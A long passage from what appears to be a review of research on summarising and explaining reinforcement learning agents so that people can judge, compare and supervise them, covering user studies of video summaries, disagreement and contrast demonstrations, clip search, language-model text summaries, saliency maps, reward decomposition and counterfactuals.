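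Favourable clips hid the hesitant agent's weaknesses, and unfavourable clips made people underestimate the strong agent. When viewers saw one clip of each type, they were the least confident and their judgements were still poor, perhaps because half of the clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure.

Summaries that mixed common and rare situations worked best on these three questions, so such a mixture is a sensible starting point. But with eleven kinds of summary and many questions, one kind could come out ahead partly by luck. The same mixture did poorly at showing where the agent that avoided water spent its time.

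Viewers who saw a single longer clip, which followed an agent from a bad position to a good one, also ranked the three agents fairly accurately and were the most confident in their answers. For a user with very little time, showing one complete recovery may be more useful than showing several unconnected moments.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and a short description of what each clip represents. Amir and Amir likewise want summaries to convey how likely each situation is. A caption such as "this happened in 1 of 50 games" would correct the impression that the agent crashes a fifth of the time, with almost no extra effort for the viewer.

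Showing only selected moments can make an agent look better than it is, even if nobody intends this. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts use, which usually show only successes, and stress that HIGHLIGHTS is meant to include failures too. But a well-trained agent often does well in states where it estimates that a lot is at stake, so clips of those states tend to show it at its best. In the driving study, people who had seen critical states were less willing to take over from either policy than people who had seen random states or ordinary driving. This reluctance is an improvement in scenes the policy could handle, but it could be dangerous in those where the worse policy failed.

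A seller can also deliberately make an agent look better than it is. Different simulated games produce different summaries, so a company could make twenty and publish the most impressive one. Buyers would be better protected if they chose the test situations and the formula for selecting moments, and if the seller had to include the agent's failure rate with the summary.

### Trust ratings and correct answers

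If viewers draw wrong conclusions from clips, numbers may help them more. Pierson tested this in a thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, later published in a journal as *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024). The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Ms. Pac-Man. An altered version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made the videos and collected data about how the agents played. The 232 participants saw a video summary, an explanation built from the data, or a combination of the two. They then predicted the agents' next moves, identified important areas and risks, and judged the agents' overall ability.

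The explanations built from data led to more correct answers overall than the videos did, though the videos helped more on some questions. This supports the proposal to put figures beside clips. It also suggests that video summaries have been outperforming weak alternatives, since the studies by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues compared them only with other selections of clips.

The thesis also found that people's reported trust did not directly follow their performance, and concluded that researchers should measure the two separately. This fits the driving study, where people's take-over choices distinguished the policies better than their trust ratings did, and the Pac-Man experiments, where people's confidence often did not match their accuracy.

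More recent work measures understanding in ways that are closer to a real decision. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) asks people whether they would rather let an agent act or do the task themselves, and to rate its skill against their own. It also checks whether the agent they prefer is better, both on the game board they saw and on average over a fixed set of 18 boards. Someone who is right about the board they saw but wrong about the average has learned how the agent handles one example and wrongly assumed that it does as well elsewhere.

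## How should a summary fit the decision the user has to make?

A user who has watched five clips of an agent has to guess what it will do everywhere else. The clips help only if they lead to good guesses in the situations that matter for the user's decision. A driver needs to know where to take over, a buyer needs to know how two agents differ, and someone whose agent was just updated needs to know whether the new version is better. HIGHLIGHTS and critical states choose clips the same way for all three.

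### Choosing examples for a user who extrapolates

A designer can instead start from a model of how the user extrapolates, and search for the examples from which this modelled user could work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the goal as choosing the summary T that maximises

ρ( π̂(T, M), π* )

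Here T contains a fixed number of states with the agent's action in each, and M is the assumed model of the user. The modelled user would infer the policy π̂ from T, and the agent's real policy is π*. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for instance by the share of unseen states in which they give the same action.

Researchers have mainly tried two models of the user. In inverse reinforcement learning, the user infers from the agent's behaviour what reward it seems to pursue, then predicts that it will take actions that earn that reward. In imitation learning, the user ignores the reward and expects the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar example.

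Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second of delay and w points for every close pass, and the user doesn't know w. In one clip the car waits 4 seconds to avoid a close pass, so w is at least 4. In another it passes close because waiting would have taken 10 seconds, so w is at most 10. A user who infers the reward can predict that the car will wait 3 seconds to avoid passing close to a cyclist, even though neither clip contained one. This user would learn nothing from a clip of an empty road, because the car drives the same way there whatever w is. A user who instead predicts by copying the most similar clip may have no idea what the car will do near a cyclist until they see a clip with one.

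A summary should show a few revealing trade-offs to people who infer the agent's rewards, and many kinds of scene to people who copy examples.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the reward-based approach for teaching people how a simulated car drives. A perfect reasoner would rule out every reward under which the observed driving was not exactly optimal. People can't judge driving that precisely, so the researchers also tried looser models of the learner, in which an example rules out only rewards that would have produced clearly different driving, or just makes them less likely. One of the looser models produced examples that helped people predict how the car would behave in new situations significantly better than examples chosen for a perfect reasoner. The others did about equally well. Teaching also worked better when the examples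 covered every strategy the car might use, such as merging behind another car as well as cutting in front of it.

The cars in that study always drove optimally for their reward, but a trained agent may not. Users also can't be sure of an agent's goal if every available example fits more than one, as in the CoinRun agent's training levels.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to show people an agent's numerical rewards and costs overwhelmed them when the policy was complex. The paper uses demonstrations instead and describes two refinements from teaching: introducing a complicated policy in stages, and adding lessons that correct misunderstandings left by the first lesson.

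### When the assumed user is wrong

Lage and colleagues used two tasks to test what happens when a designer assumes the wrong kind of user. In the first, a simulation of HIV treatment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning used six blood measurements to decide which of two drugs to give, if any. In the second, a grid of coloured tiles, each colour had a value, and a program calculated the best route instead of learning it by trial and error.

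In the study, 147 people each saw one summary and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 for HIV and 0.20 for the grid. The table compares the participants' accuracy with that of two simulated users on the same nine states.

| Task | Summary designed for someone who | Simulated copier | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
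| HIV | copies examples | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | infers the reward | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | copies examples | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | infers the reward | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78 per cent of people described matching each new patient to similar ones in the summary, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. The summary designed for this kind of matching helped them significantly, but only by about one more correct answer in nine.

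In the grid task, 27 per cent of participants described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no difference. People who described inferring a goal got 66 per cent of their predictions right, compared with 27 per cent for those who described copying, but these groups had only 20 and 11 members. More careful participants may also have been better at both doing the task and describing what they did.

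The nine HIV questions probably make a mismatched summary look more harmful than it is. Over all unseen states, the simulated copier's accuracy fell only from 0.89 to 0.76 when it received the wrong summary, but on the nine test states it fell from 0.67 to 0.33. Randomly chosen questions might therefore have shown a smaller benefit from a matching summary for people too.

Neither model captured everything people did. Some people compared the shapes of the bar charts showing the blood measurements. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour. A designer using this approach should first ask a few intended users to predict the agent's actions and explain their reasoning. Even then, people who predict fewer than half of an agent's actions correctly are in a poor position to supervise it.

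### Starting from what the user believes

The best next example also depends on what a user has already learned. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Show Me What You Can Do* to teach people which parts of a table a robot arm could reach. A planning algorithm, not reinforcement learning, generated the arm's movements.

The program models a typical user's beliefs by giving each point on the table a probability that the robot's arm can reach it. All points start with the same probability. After each demonstration, the program updates the probabilities so that points close to the path of the robot's hand have higher values than points far from it. It then plans the next movement to pass through points that the arm can reach but the user would still doubt.

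To do this, the planner adds a penalty for each point on the path. The penalty grows with exp(β(b − f)), where b is the user's estimated belief that the arm can reach the point and f is 1 if it can. With β = 1, the penalty for a reachable point is 0.90 if the user already gives it a 0.9 chance, but 0.45 if the user gives it a 0.2 chance. The planner also penalizes jerky movement, to balance teaching value against smoothness.

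In the experiment, 202 people watched four demonstrations by each of three simulated robots and marked the places they thought each could reach. They then took turns with the robot to clear four objects from a table. Two objects were out of the robot's reach, so the person had to pick those up to get the full score.

People's estimates were 65 per cent more accurate with the belief-based demonstrations than with demonstrations planned as if the user learned nothing from one to the next, and 32 per cent more accurate than with demonstrations that simply moved the hand from one unvisited place to another. In the shared task, the belief-based group scored significantly higher than the group whose demonstrations did not account for learning, but not significantly higher than the group that saw the hand move between unvisited places.

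How strongly people agreed in the questionnaire that they could rely on the robot had almost no correlation (0.019) with how well they relied on it when clearing the table.

The program worked from a simulated belief and did not ask participants what they thought between demonstrations. Someone who initially believed that the arm could reach the whole table would have needed different demonstrations. Such a person is also hard to correct with this method, because every demonstration shows a place the hand can reach, and the viewer must infer its limits from where it never goes.

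Reach is also an unusually simple ability, because an arm that can reach one point can usually reach the points next to it. But a trained agent's competence can change abruptly between situations that look alike, as KataGo's did with ring attacks, so a user who extrapolates from nearby examples can badly misjudge what the agent can do.

### Deciding when to take over

In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) designed summaries for people who watch an agent and may take over from it. In their formal setting, the user can step in at any moment, at a fixed cost c, and then acts for h steps before the agent resumes.

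Suppose the penalty c for taking over is 10 points. If the user's actions would earn 30 points more than the agent's, taking over gains 20. If they would earn only 4 more, taking over loses 6. Users could in principle calculate the best moments to step in if they knew both policies, but they don't know the agent's, so the summary has to show them where the agent does badly.

Menkes and colleagues argue that a summary for this purpose shouldn't aim to reconstruct the whole policy. A car may change lanes needlessly on an empty road, but its driver has no reason to take over, however common empty roads are. They propose three ways to score a candidate summary:

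- **Uncertainty.** The researchers train a group of neural networks to estimate Q-values from the summary alone, and another group from all the recorded episodes. They divide the variation among the networks trained on the summary by the variation among those trained on everything. A low score is better.
- **Error in Q-values.** They take the average estimate from each group and calculate the squared difference between the two. A low score is again better.
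- **Predicted actions.** They train a model to predict actions from the states in the summary, then measure how much probability it gives to the agent's actual actions in episodes it hasn't seen. A high score is better.

There are about 2.5 billion ways to pick five episodes out of 200, and scoring every possible summary would take too long, so the researchers use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random summaries, keeps some of those with good scores, and makes new ones by mixing episodes from two good summaries. It also adds new random summaries in each round so the search doesn't settle too early.

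They tested the approach with a car trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated four-lane motorway. To plant a fault, they made the car only accelerate or only slow down whenever it was in the leftmost lane. Each of the 160 participants saw a summary of five episodes that scored either high or low for predicted actions. Participants then looked at ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would rather take control. Five pairs had a right answer, because the car was about to act badly in one scene. People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

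This result shows that more informative clips can help people find a fault. It is weaker evidence for fitting a summary to the take-over decision, because the researchers tested only the predicted-actions score. That score rewards predicting the agent's actions in all recorded states, including empty roads, which is close to the goal they had argued against. None of the three scores includes the drawbacks of taking over or the user's driving skill. The researchers compared the method only with low-scoring summaries, so the study doesn't show whether it beats HIGHLIGHTS or random clips.

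Participants had to choose one scene from every pair and faced no penalty for taking control. The study therefore measured whether they knew where the car was weak, but not whether they would step in too often. A nervous driver who would take control in both scenes could still get every answer right.

An earlier pilot study found that people give collisions too much weight. Participants saw a summary of one agent and had to pick that agent out from several. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to match it to scenes with collisions, regardless of the agents' speed and lane changes. For a take-over decision, remembering which lane a car was in is much more useful than remembering that it crashed.

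### Comparing two agents

Separate summaries are often poor at showing how two agents differ. Two good driving agents will probably rate the same moments as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike. If the summaries show different moments, the viewer can't see what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, solve this by looking for states in which two agents would act differently. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

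1. It runs agent A in a simulator and checks at each step which action agent B would take.
2. When the two actions differ, it saves the state and lets B continue alone for a few steps.
3. It returns to the saved state and continues with A until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games it repeats the process with B in the lead, because the leading agent determines which situations come up.
5. It ranks the disagreements by importance and shows the top five, with both agents on the screen at once.

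To calculate importance, the program rescales each agent's Q-values to lie between 0 and 1. It then takes the state each agent has reached a few steps after the disagreement and adds A's and B's values for that state. The importance is the difference between the two totals. If the two values are 0.9 and 0.8 for the state A reaches, and 0.3 and 0.4 for the state B reaches, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. If the agents overtake a lorry on different sides but end up in the same place, the importance is 0.

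The first experiment used three Frogger agents trained by reinforcement learning, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four people tried to pick the better agent from each pair. Those who saw where the agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

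The method did less well in a second experiment, where 45 people judged what different motorway drivers prioritised, such as speed or distance from other cars. It had a significant advantage for only one of the two pairs of drivers, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

The formula for importance may be part of the problem. Suppose a fast driver values its own outcome at 0.9 and a cautious driver's at 0.2, while the cautious driver values its own at 0.9 and the fast driver's at 0.2. Each outcome totals 1.1, so the disagreement scores 0 and is left out of the summary, even though a buyer who prefers caution would want to see it. The formula works best when both agents value the same outcomes and one is better at reaching them. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements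 in the same way, but uses them to compare what the agents prefer.

The disagreement summaries did not make people significantly more confident or more satisfied in either experiment, so a company that chose between the two methods by asking customers which they liked could easily miss the improvement in accuracy.

### Deciding whether to accept an update

Users face a similar comparison when somebody updates an agent they already know. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites earlier research in which people often trusted an agent as much or more after an update, whether or not its performance had improved. Its experiment tested whether the right demonstration could correct this.

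Participants supervised an agent that moved around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked actions they would have done differently. The system then proposed an update without retraining the agent. It had six policies already trained by reinforcement learning, and from those close to the current one it picked the policy that agreed most with the participant's corrections.

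The analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message about the update, which took effect automatically |
| Same scene | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had given feedback |
| Random scene | 76 | Both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

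Among people who received only a notice, 65 per cent of the updates improved the agent's average score over the 18 boards. Someone who accepted every update would have made the right choice about two thirds of the time, so the test is whether people reject the harmful updates.

When an update made the agent worse on average, the contrast group made the correct judgement 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the same-scene group. If 35 updates in 100 were harmful, people who saw contrasts would accept about 10 of the harmful ones, while people who saw the same scene again would accept about 20. The contrast group was also slightly better at judging helpful updates, so the demonstrations didn't just make people more suspicious.

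Replaying the same scene worked better for the narrower question of whether the update had helped on that board. When it had, the same-scene group was right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the contrast group. Replay is therefore the better choice for a user who cares about one fixed situation, such as a robot working in a single warehouse aisle.

Satisfaction ratings did not reflect these differences. They averaged 4.98 out of 7 for the same scene, 4.90 for contrasts and 4.61 for random scenes, and the gaps could have been due to chance. People who saw the same scene did give significantly higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. They could see what had changed, but many still misjudged whether the agent had improved overall.

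After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. The contrast group delegated more often than the random-scene group (p = 0.02). It also delegated more often than the same-scene and notice-only groups, but those differences were marginal (p = 0.068 and 0.078), even with one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. The contrast group was the only one in which people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't, which is a good sign. But participants on average considered the agent worse than themselves, and the reported results don't compare its scores with what they would have earned, so it is unclear whether more of them should have delegated.

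The contrast method also requires information a developer may not have. To find the board with the largest difference, the system has to score both versions according to what the user wants. A developer who can do that for 18 boards can also tell the user the average change, which answers the question directly.

Showing users only the largest difference can also mislead them. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on an 18th, the average improves by 0.39 points, but the contrast demonstration shows only the loss. The reverse case is more dangerous, because one large gain can hide many small losses. Showing the largest gain and the largest loss beside the average would protect users against both errors.

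### Letting users choose the clips

A designer may not know which decision a user has in mind. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) therefore lets users search a library of the agent's recorded behaviour for clips. Users use menus to specify how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should happen in between. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car.

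The system translates each request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Users never see these formulas. The system searches the recordings for stretches that match the request. The motorway version allows 30,000 different requests.

Forty people without training in logic tried the system after about ten minutes of instruction. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, around 90 per cent answered correctly. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on what happens in between.

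In a second study, thirteen graduate students looked for a planted fault in a car trained by reinforcement learning. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then it tried to hit other vehicles. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. By the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers.

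These numbers are too small to show which tool is better, but the students' behavior is informative. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers included the correct trigger in their early guesses. Three of them later dropped it for a vaguer answer, and viewers complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to test their ideas. Only two of the eight ASQ-IT users included the correct trigger in their early guesses, but six revised their guesses after searching for evidence, and four of those six ended with a better answer.

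Searching for clips can also make users trust the agent too much, because the system returns only clips that match the request. One student asked for clips that ended in lane 1 to see whether the car could get there or would crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that failed attempts would not appear. A user who asks to see a car move from lane 1 to lane 4 will see it succeed in every clip, even if it usually fails. The system could reduce this risk by reporting how many recorded attempts succeeded, or by encouraging users to make requests that don't specify how the clip ends.

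Users also have to think of the right question. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using searches to look more closely. They also propose letting users type questions in ordinary language for a language model to translate, but warn that these requests could be less precise than those made through the menus.

Teams of agents make both summaries and searches harder to design. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a method for each in small studies with 20 and 21 people. According to the paper, showing each agent's most likely behaviour separately can misrepresent the team. Suppose two robots coordinate so that exactly one uses door A and the other picks door B or C at random. If each robot uses door A half the time, that door is the most likely choice for both, so separate summaries would show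 both robots using it, which never happens.

### Summaries in words

A written summary can describe patterns that a viewer would need many clips to notice. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) produces one by recording 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour, using fixed rules to turn every observation and action into a sentence, and giving this log to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model writes ten summaries, and the program selects one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

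The test used seven agents in simple grid environments, six trained by reinforcement learning and one that acted at random. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own descriptions. The model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points. The students supported 82 per cent of the model's points, counting partial agreement as half.

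One summary claimed, without support, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent receives a view of its surroundings at every step, so the language model had described ordinary input as a deliberate habit. Another summary described an agent that unlocks doors as efficient, with "near-maximal" rewards. Over 500 test episodes, that agent averaged 0.73 out of a possible score close to 1, and it failed to open the door about one time in fourteen. A user who read only the summary would probably not expect that many failures.

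Of 192 participants, 75.5 per cent thought the text summary was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent, and participants rated it higher on every measure. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent, those who read the text did not do significantly better than those who watched the video. For one of the three agents, readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

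Participants' comments suggest why fluent text may lead to overtrust. One participant called the written summary "objective" and said interpreting the video was subjective. Others said the text explained why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it revealed the agent's code. The language model was given only a log of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons in the summary were guesses. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-4 Turbo, but the log would still not contain the agent's reasons.

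A text summary, like a video summary, can't cover situations that never came up in the recorded episodes, and a confidently worded paragraph gives the reader even less reason than a video to wonder what is missing.

Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern the text describes, so that readers can check it against the agent's behaviour. Clips that only illustrate a pattern would be weak evidence, because a pattern that holds half of the time also produces plenty of examples. A search like ASQ-IT's could test the pattern by looking for counterexamples. For example, to test whether an agent always turns towards the nearest key, the program should look for cases in which the agent turned away, show some of them, and report how many there were.

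## Does explaining single decisions make trust more accurate?

A local explanation explains one action in one state using the agent's own calculations, which a log of its behaviour leaves out. In user studies, local explanations have often helped people work out what goal an agent is pursuing, but there is little evidence so far that they make people's trust match the agent's real competence more closely.

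### Three ways to explain one action

In the earlier example, a car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing because braking has a Q-value of 12 and driving on has a Q-value of −80.

A saliency map highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affected its output. A program can make one by changing part of the scene and recording how much a Q-value changes. If erasing a pedestrian raises the value of driving on from −80 to 16, while erasing a parked car changes it by only 1 point, the pedestrian appears bright on the map and the car dark. Other methods work backwards through the neural network, dividing the Q-value among the neurons that contributed to it until every pixel has a share.

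Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the kinds of reward the agent expects:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

Here c stands for a type of reward, such as progress or comfort. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and takes the action with the highest total. At the crossing, the numbers might be:

| Action | Progress | Comfort | Collision | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 14 | −2 | 0 | 12 |
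| Drive on | 16 | 0 | −96 | −80 |

The car gives up 2 points of progress and 2 of comfort to avoid a likely collision. Developers have to split the reward before training, so a buyer can't get these figures from an agent that learned from one combined reward.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the scene that would have led the agent to act differently. For example, if the crossing had been empty, the car would have driven on. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) generate such scenes for agents that play video games from images. They sort recorded images by the action the agent took, then train a neural network to turn an image from one group into a similar image that belongs in another. The training favours images that look real, fit the new action, and can be turned back into the original.

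These explanations can be wrong. Three Pac-Man agents shown the altered scenes took the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, so a user who believed the explanations would learn something false in about half of such cases. Reward decomposition avoids this problem because it shows the values the agent actually compares, though the agent's forecasts may still be wrong.

### What people learn from explanations

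*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. A reinforcement learning agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each target and then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw the reward decomposition as bars for six types of expected reward, and one saw both.

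At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the advantage from reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), while the advantage from saliency maps was marginally significant (p = 0.086).

However, participants' predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. At one of these points, some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, while people with none could apply a simple rule that happened to be right, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". Explanations that help users describe an agent but not predict it do little to help them decide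 when to take over.

Reward decomposition works particularly well for showing an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained four simulated cars and three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One car earned up to 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. The analysis covered 127 people who judged the cars and 159 who judged the Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, they said which one the agent prioritized or that it had no preference.

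People who saw reward bars did significantly better in both experiments. When asked whether that car gave more weight to speed or to lane changes, 44 per cent of those who saw bars for randomly chosen scenes were right, compared with 18 per cent of those who saw random clips without bars. With scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the figures were 55 and 26 per cent. But the bars displayed almost exactly the information needed to answer the question, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited their task too well. A passenger could also know that a car puts speed first without knowing how often it crashes.

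Saliency maps helped less when Huber and colleagues added them to videos of Pac-Man agents. When the videos showed random clips, people with maps chose the better agent in about 1.95 of 3 comparisons, compared with 1.63 for people without maps, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the maps made almost no difference to these choices. People who saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but that difference was also marginal (p = 0.088).

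Most participants who saw saliency maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. One reason may be that the maps are harder to interpret for an agent than for a program that labels photographs. If a program labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the viewer has a fairly complete explanation. Huber and colleagues point out that with an agent, the viewer must also work out how the highlighted object affects the agent's long-term behaviour.

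### Better understanding without better choices

In their counterfactual study, Huber and colleagues tested understanding and trust separately. They used three Pac-Man agents trained by reinforcement learning: one with the game's ordinary reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one rewarded for staying alive. The 81 people in the analysis saw five important scenes from each agent. Some also saw a counterfactual version of each scene, made by either the new method or an older one.

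Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, scoring a point for each agent they got right. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. They then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to earn more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual significantly improved these choices.

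The gain in understanding may be somewhat overstated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded seven from the group given the new counterfactuals and nobody from the group given no counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which couldn't apply to people who had none. The group given the new counterfactuals may therefore have contained a larger share of careful participants.

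The lack of improvement in choices is also not conclusive. The researchers planned for groups only large enough to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

### Why understanding may not improve trust

An explanation can describe a decision accurately without showing whether it was a good one. A user may correctly conclude that a Pac-Man agent avoids ghosts, then wrongly expect it to score well because it survives for a long time. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts after a power pill turns them blue. To choose between these agents, users need to understand the game as well as the agents' strategies.

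Saliency maps have this limitation too. A map may highlight a pedestrian both when a car brakes and when it speeds up to get past first. Reward decomposition can reveal more. If a badly trained car predicted a collision penalty of only −0.5 for driving on, a user who could see the pedestrian would know that something was wrong. But this works only if the user looks at that scene and has some idea of what the penalty should be.

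Even a perfect explanation of one decision doesn't show the agent's success rate. A passenger who understands why a self-driving car braked at one crossing still doesn't know whether it would brake at 99 out of 100 similar crossings or only 60.

People may also trust an agent more simply because it comes with an explanation. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. Something similar may have happened in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), where 70 people watched an agent fail in four scenarios. Those who also saw images explaining its failures gave significantly higher trust ratings (p = 0.034), although everyone had seen the same failures.

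The questionnaire asked about trust in "the tool", so another possible explanation for that result is that some participants were rating the error reports, which did help them, rather than the agent. If so, their higher ratings were reasonable.

Users can also trust an agent because they misread what an explanation shows about its competence. In pilot tests of saliency maps by Huber and colleagues, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many parts of the screen. They assumed it was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what mattered.

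Finally, researchers may fail to detect better trust because their measures are too coarse. Suppose someone learns from a counterfactual that a Pac-Man agent gets trapped when ghosts approach from both sides. They would then know when to take over, but may still choose the same agent as before when asked which one survives longer. Researchers could test this better by asking people whether they would take over in a range of states, including some where the agent goes on to succeed and some where it fails.

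Some recent studies use even weaker measures. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports "a strong level of trust" because participants agreed with three statements. One was that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies, which people could agree with even if the agents played badly.

### Recent tests with right answers

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing explanations by asking users questions that have right answers, such as what the agent will do next or which goal it is pursuing. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a user who can follow each decision may still not understand the agent's overall behavior.

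Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents by reinforcement learning, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a scene with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

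| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The most successful explanation is closer to a behaviour summary than to an account of one decision. The reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had a forecast of negative rewards. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecast were right only about 30 per cent of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

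Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect these differences. They rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally for understanding, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the two. People who saw the description said they were "very confident" 48 times and were right in only 21 per cent of those cases.

This was a hard test for explanations that cover only the next action, since moving left can serve several goals. But a supervisor trying to infer an agent's goal from one decision would face the same difficulty. Some participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have improved the results.

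An experiment in *xSRL* (2024) came closer to measuring calibrated trust by asking people to predict whether an agent would succeed. The agent had learned to steer towards a target through reinforcement learning, and the researchers sometimes interfered with its actions. Each of the 270 participants saw one of three explanations: the agent's estimates of future reward and risk at particular moments, a diagram of its whole policy, or both combined. They then predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the target safely.

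When the agent had no protection against interference, people who saw only the local estimates answered 48 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw the diagram, with or without the estimates. With a safety mechanism in place, the figures were 69 per cent for the local estimates, 74 per cent for the diagram and 77 per cent for the combination. This suggests that explanations of single decisions work better alongside a view of the whole policy. But these figures average all three questions, so they don't show how well people predicted success. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the local estimates were better than no explanation.

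Two studies from outside reinforcement learning suggest that better-designed explanations might help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value, such as "approved at an income of £32,000" for a loan, with ones that give a range, such as "approved at any income from £32,000 to £40,000". Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved both people's understanding and the trust they showed through their decisions. A range shows how far a conclusion extends, and users likewise need to know how far an agent's competence extends.

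In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased "appropriate switching" by 12 per cent. Such evidence lets people check an answer themselves, but an agent's forecast of a collision ten seconds ahead is harder to check before it is too late to take over.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Local explanations are most useful to people who already know that an agent has failed and want to find out why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, an agent learned to make coffee in a small game world. The researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object, and participants had to work out what had changed.

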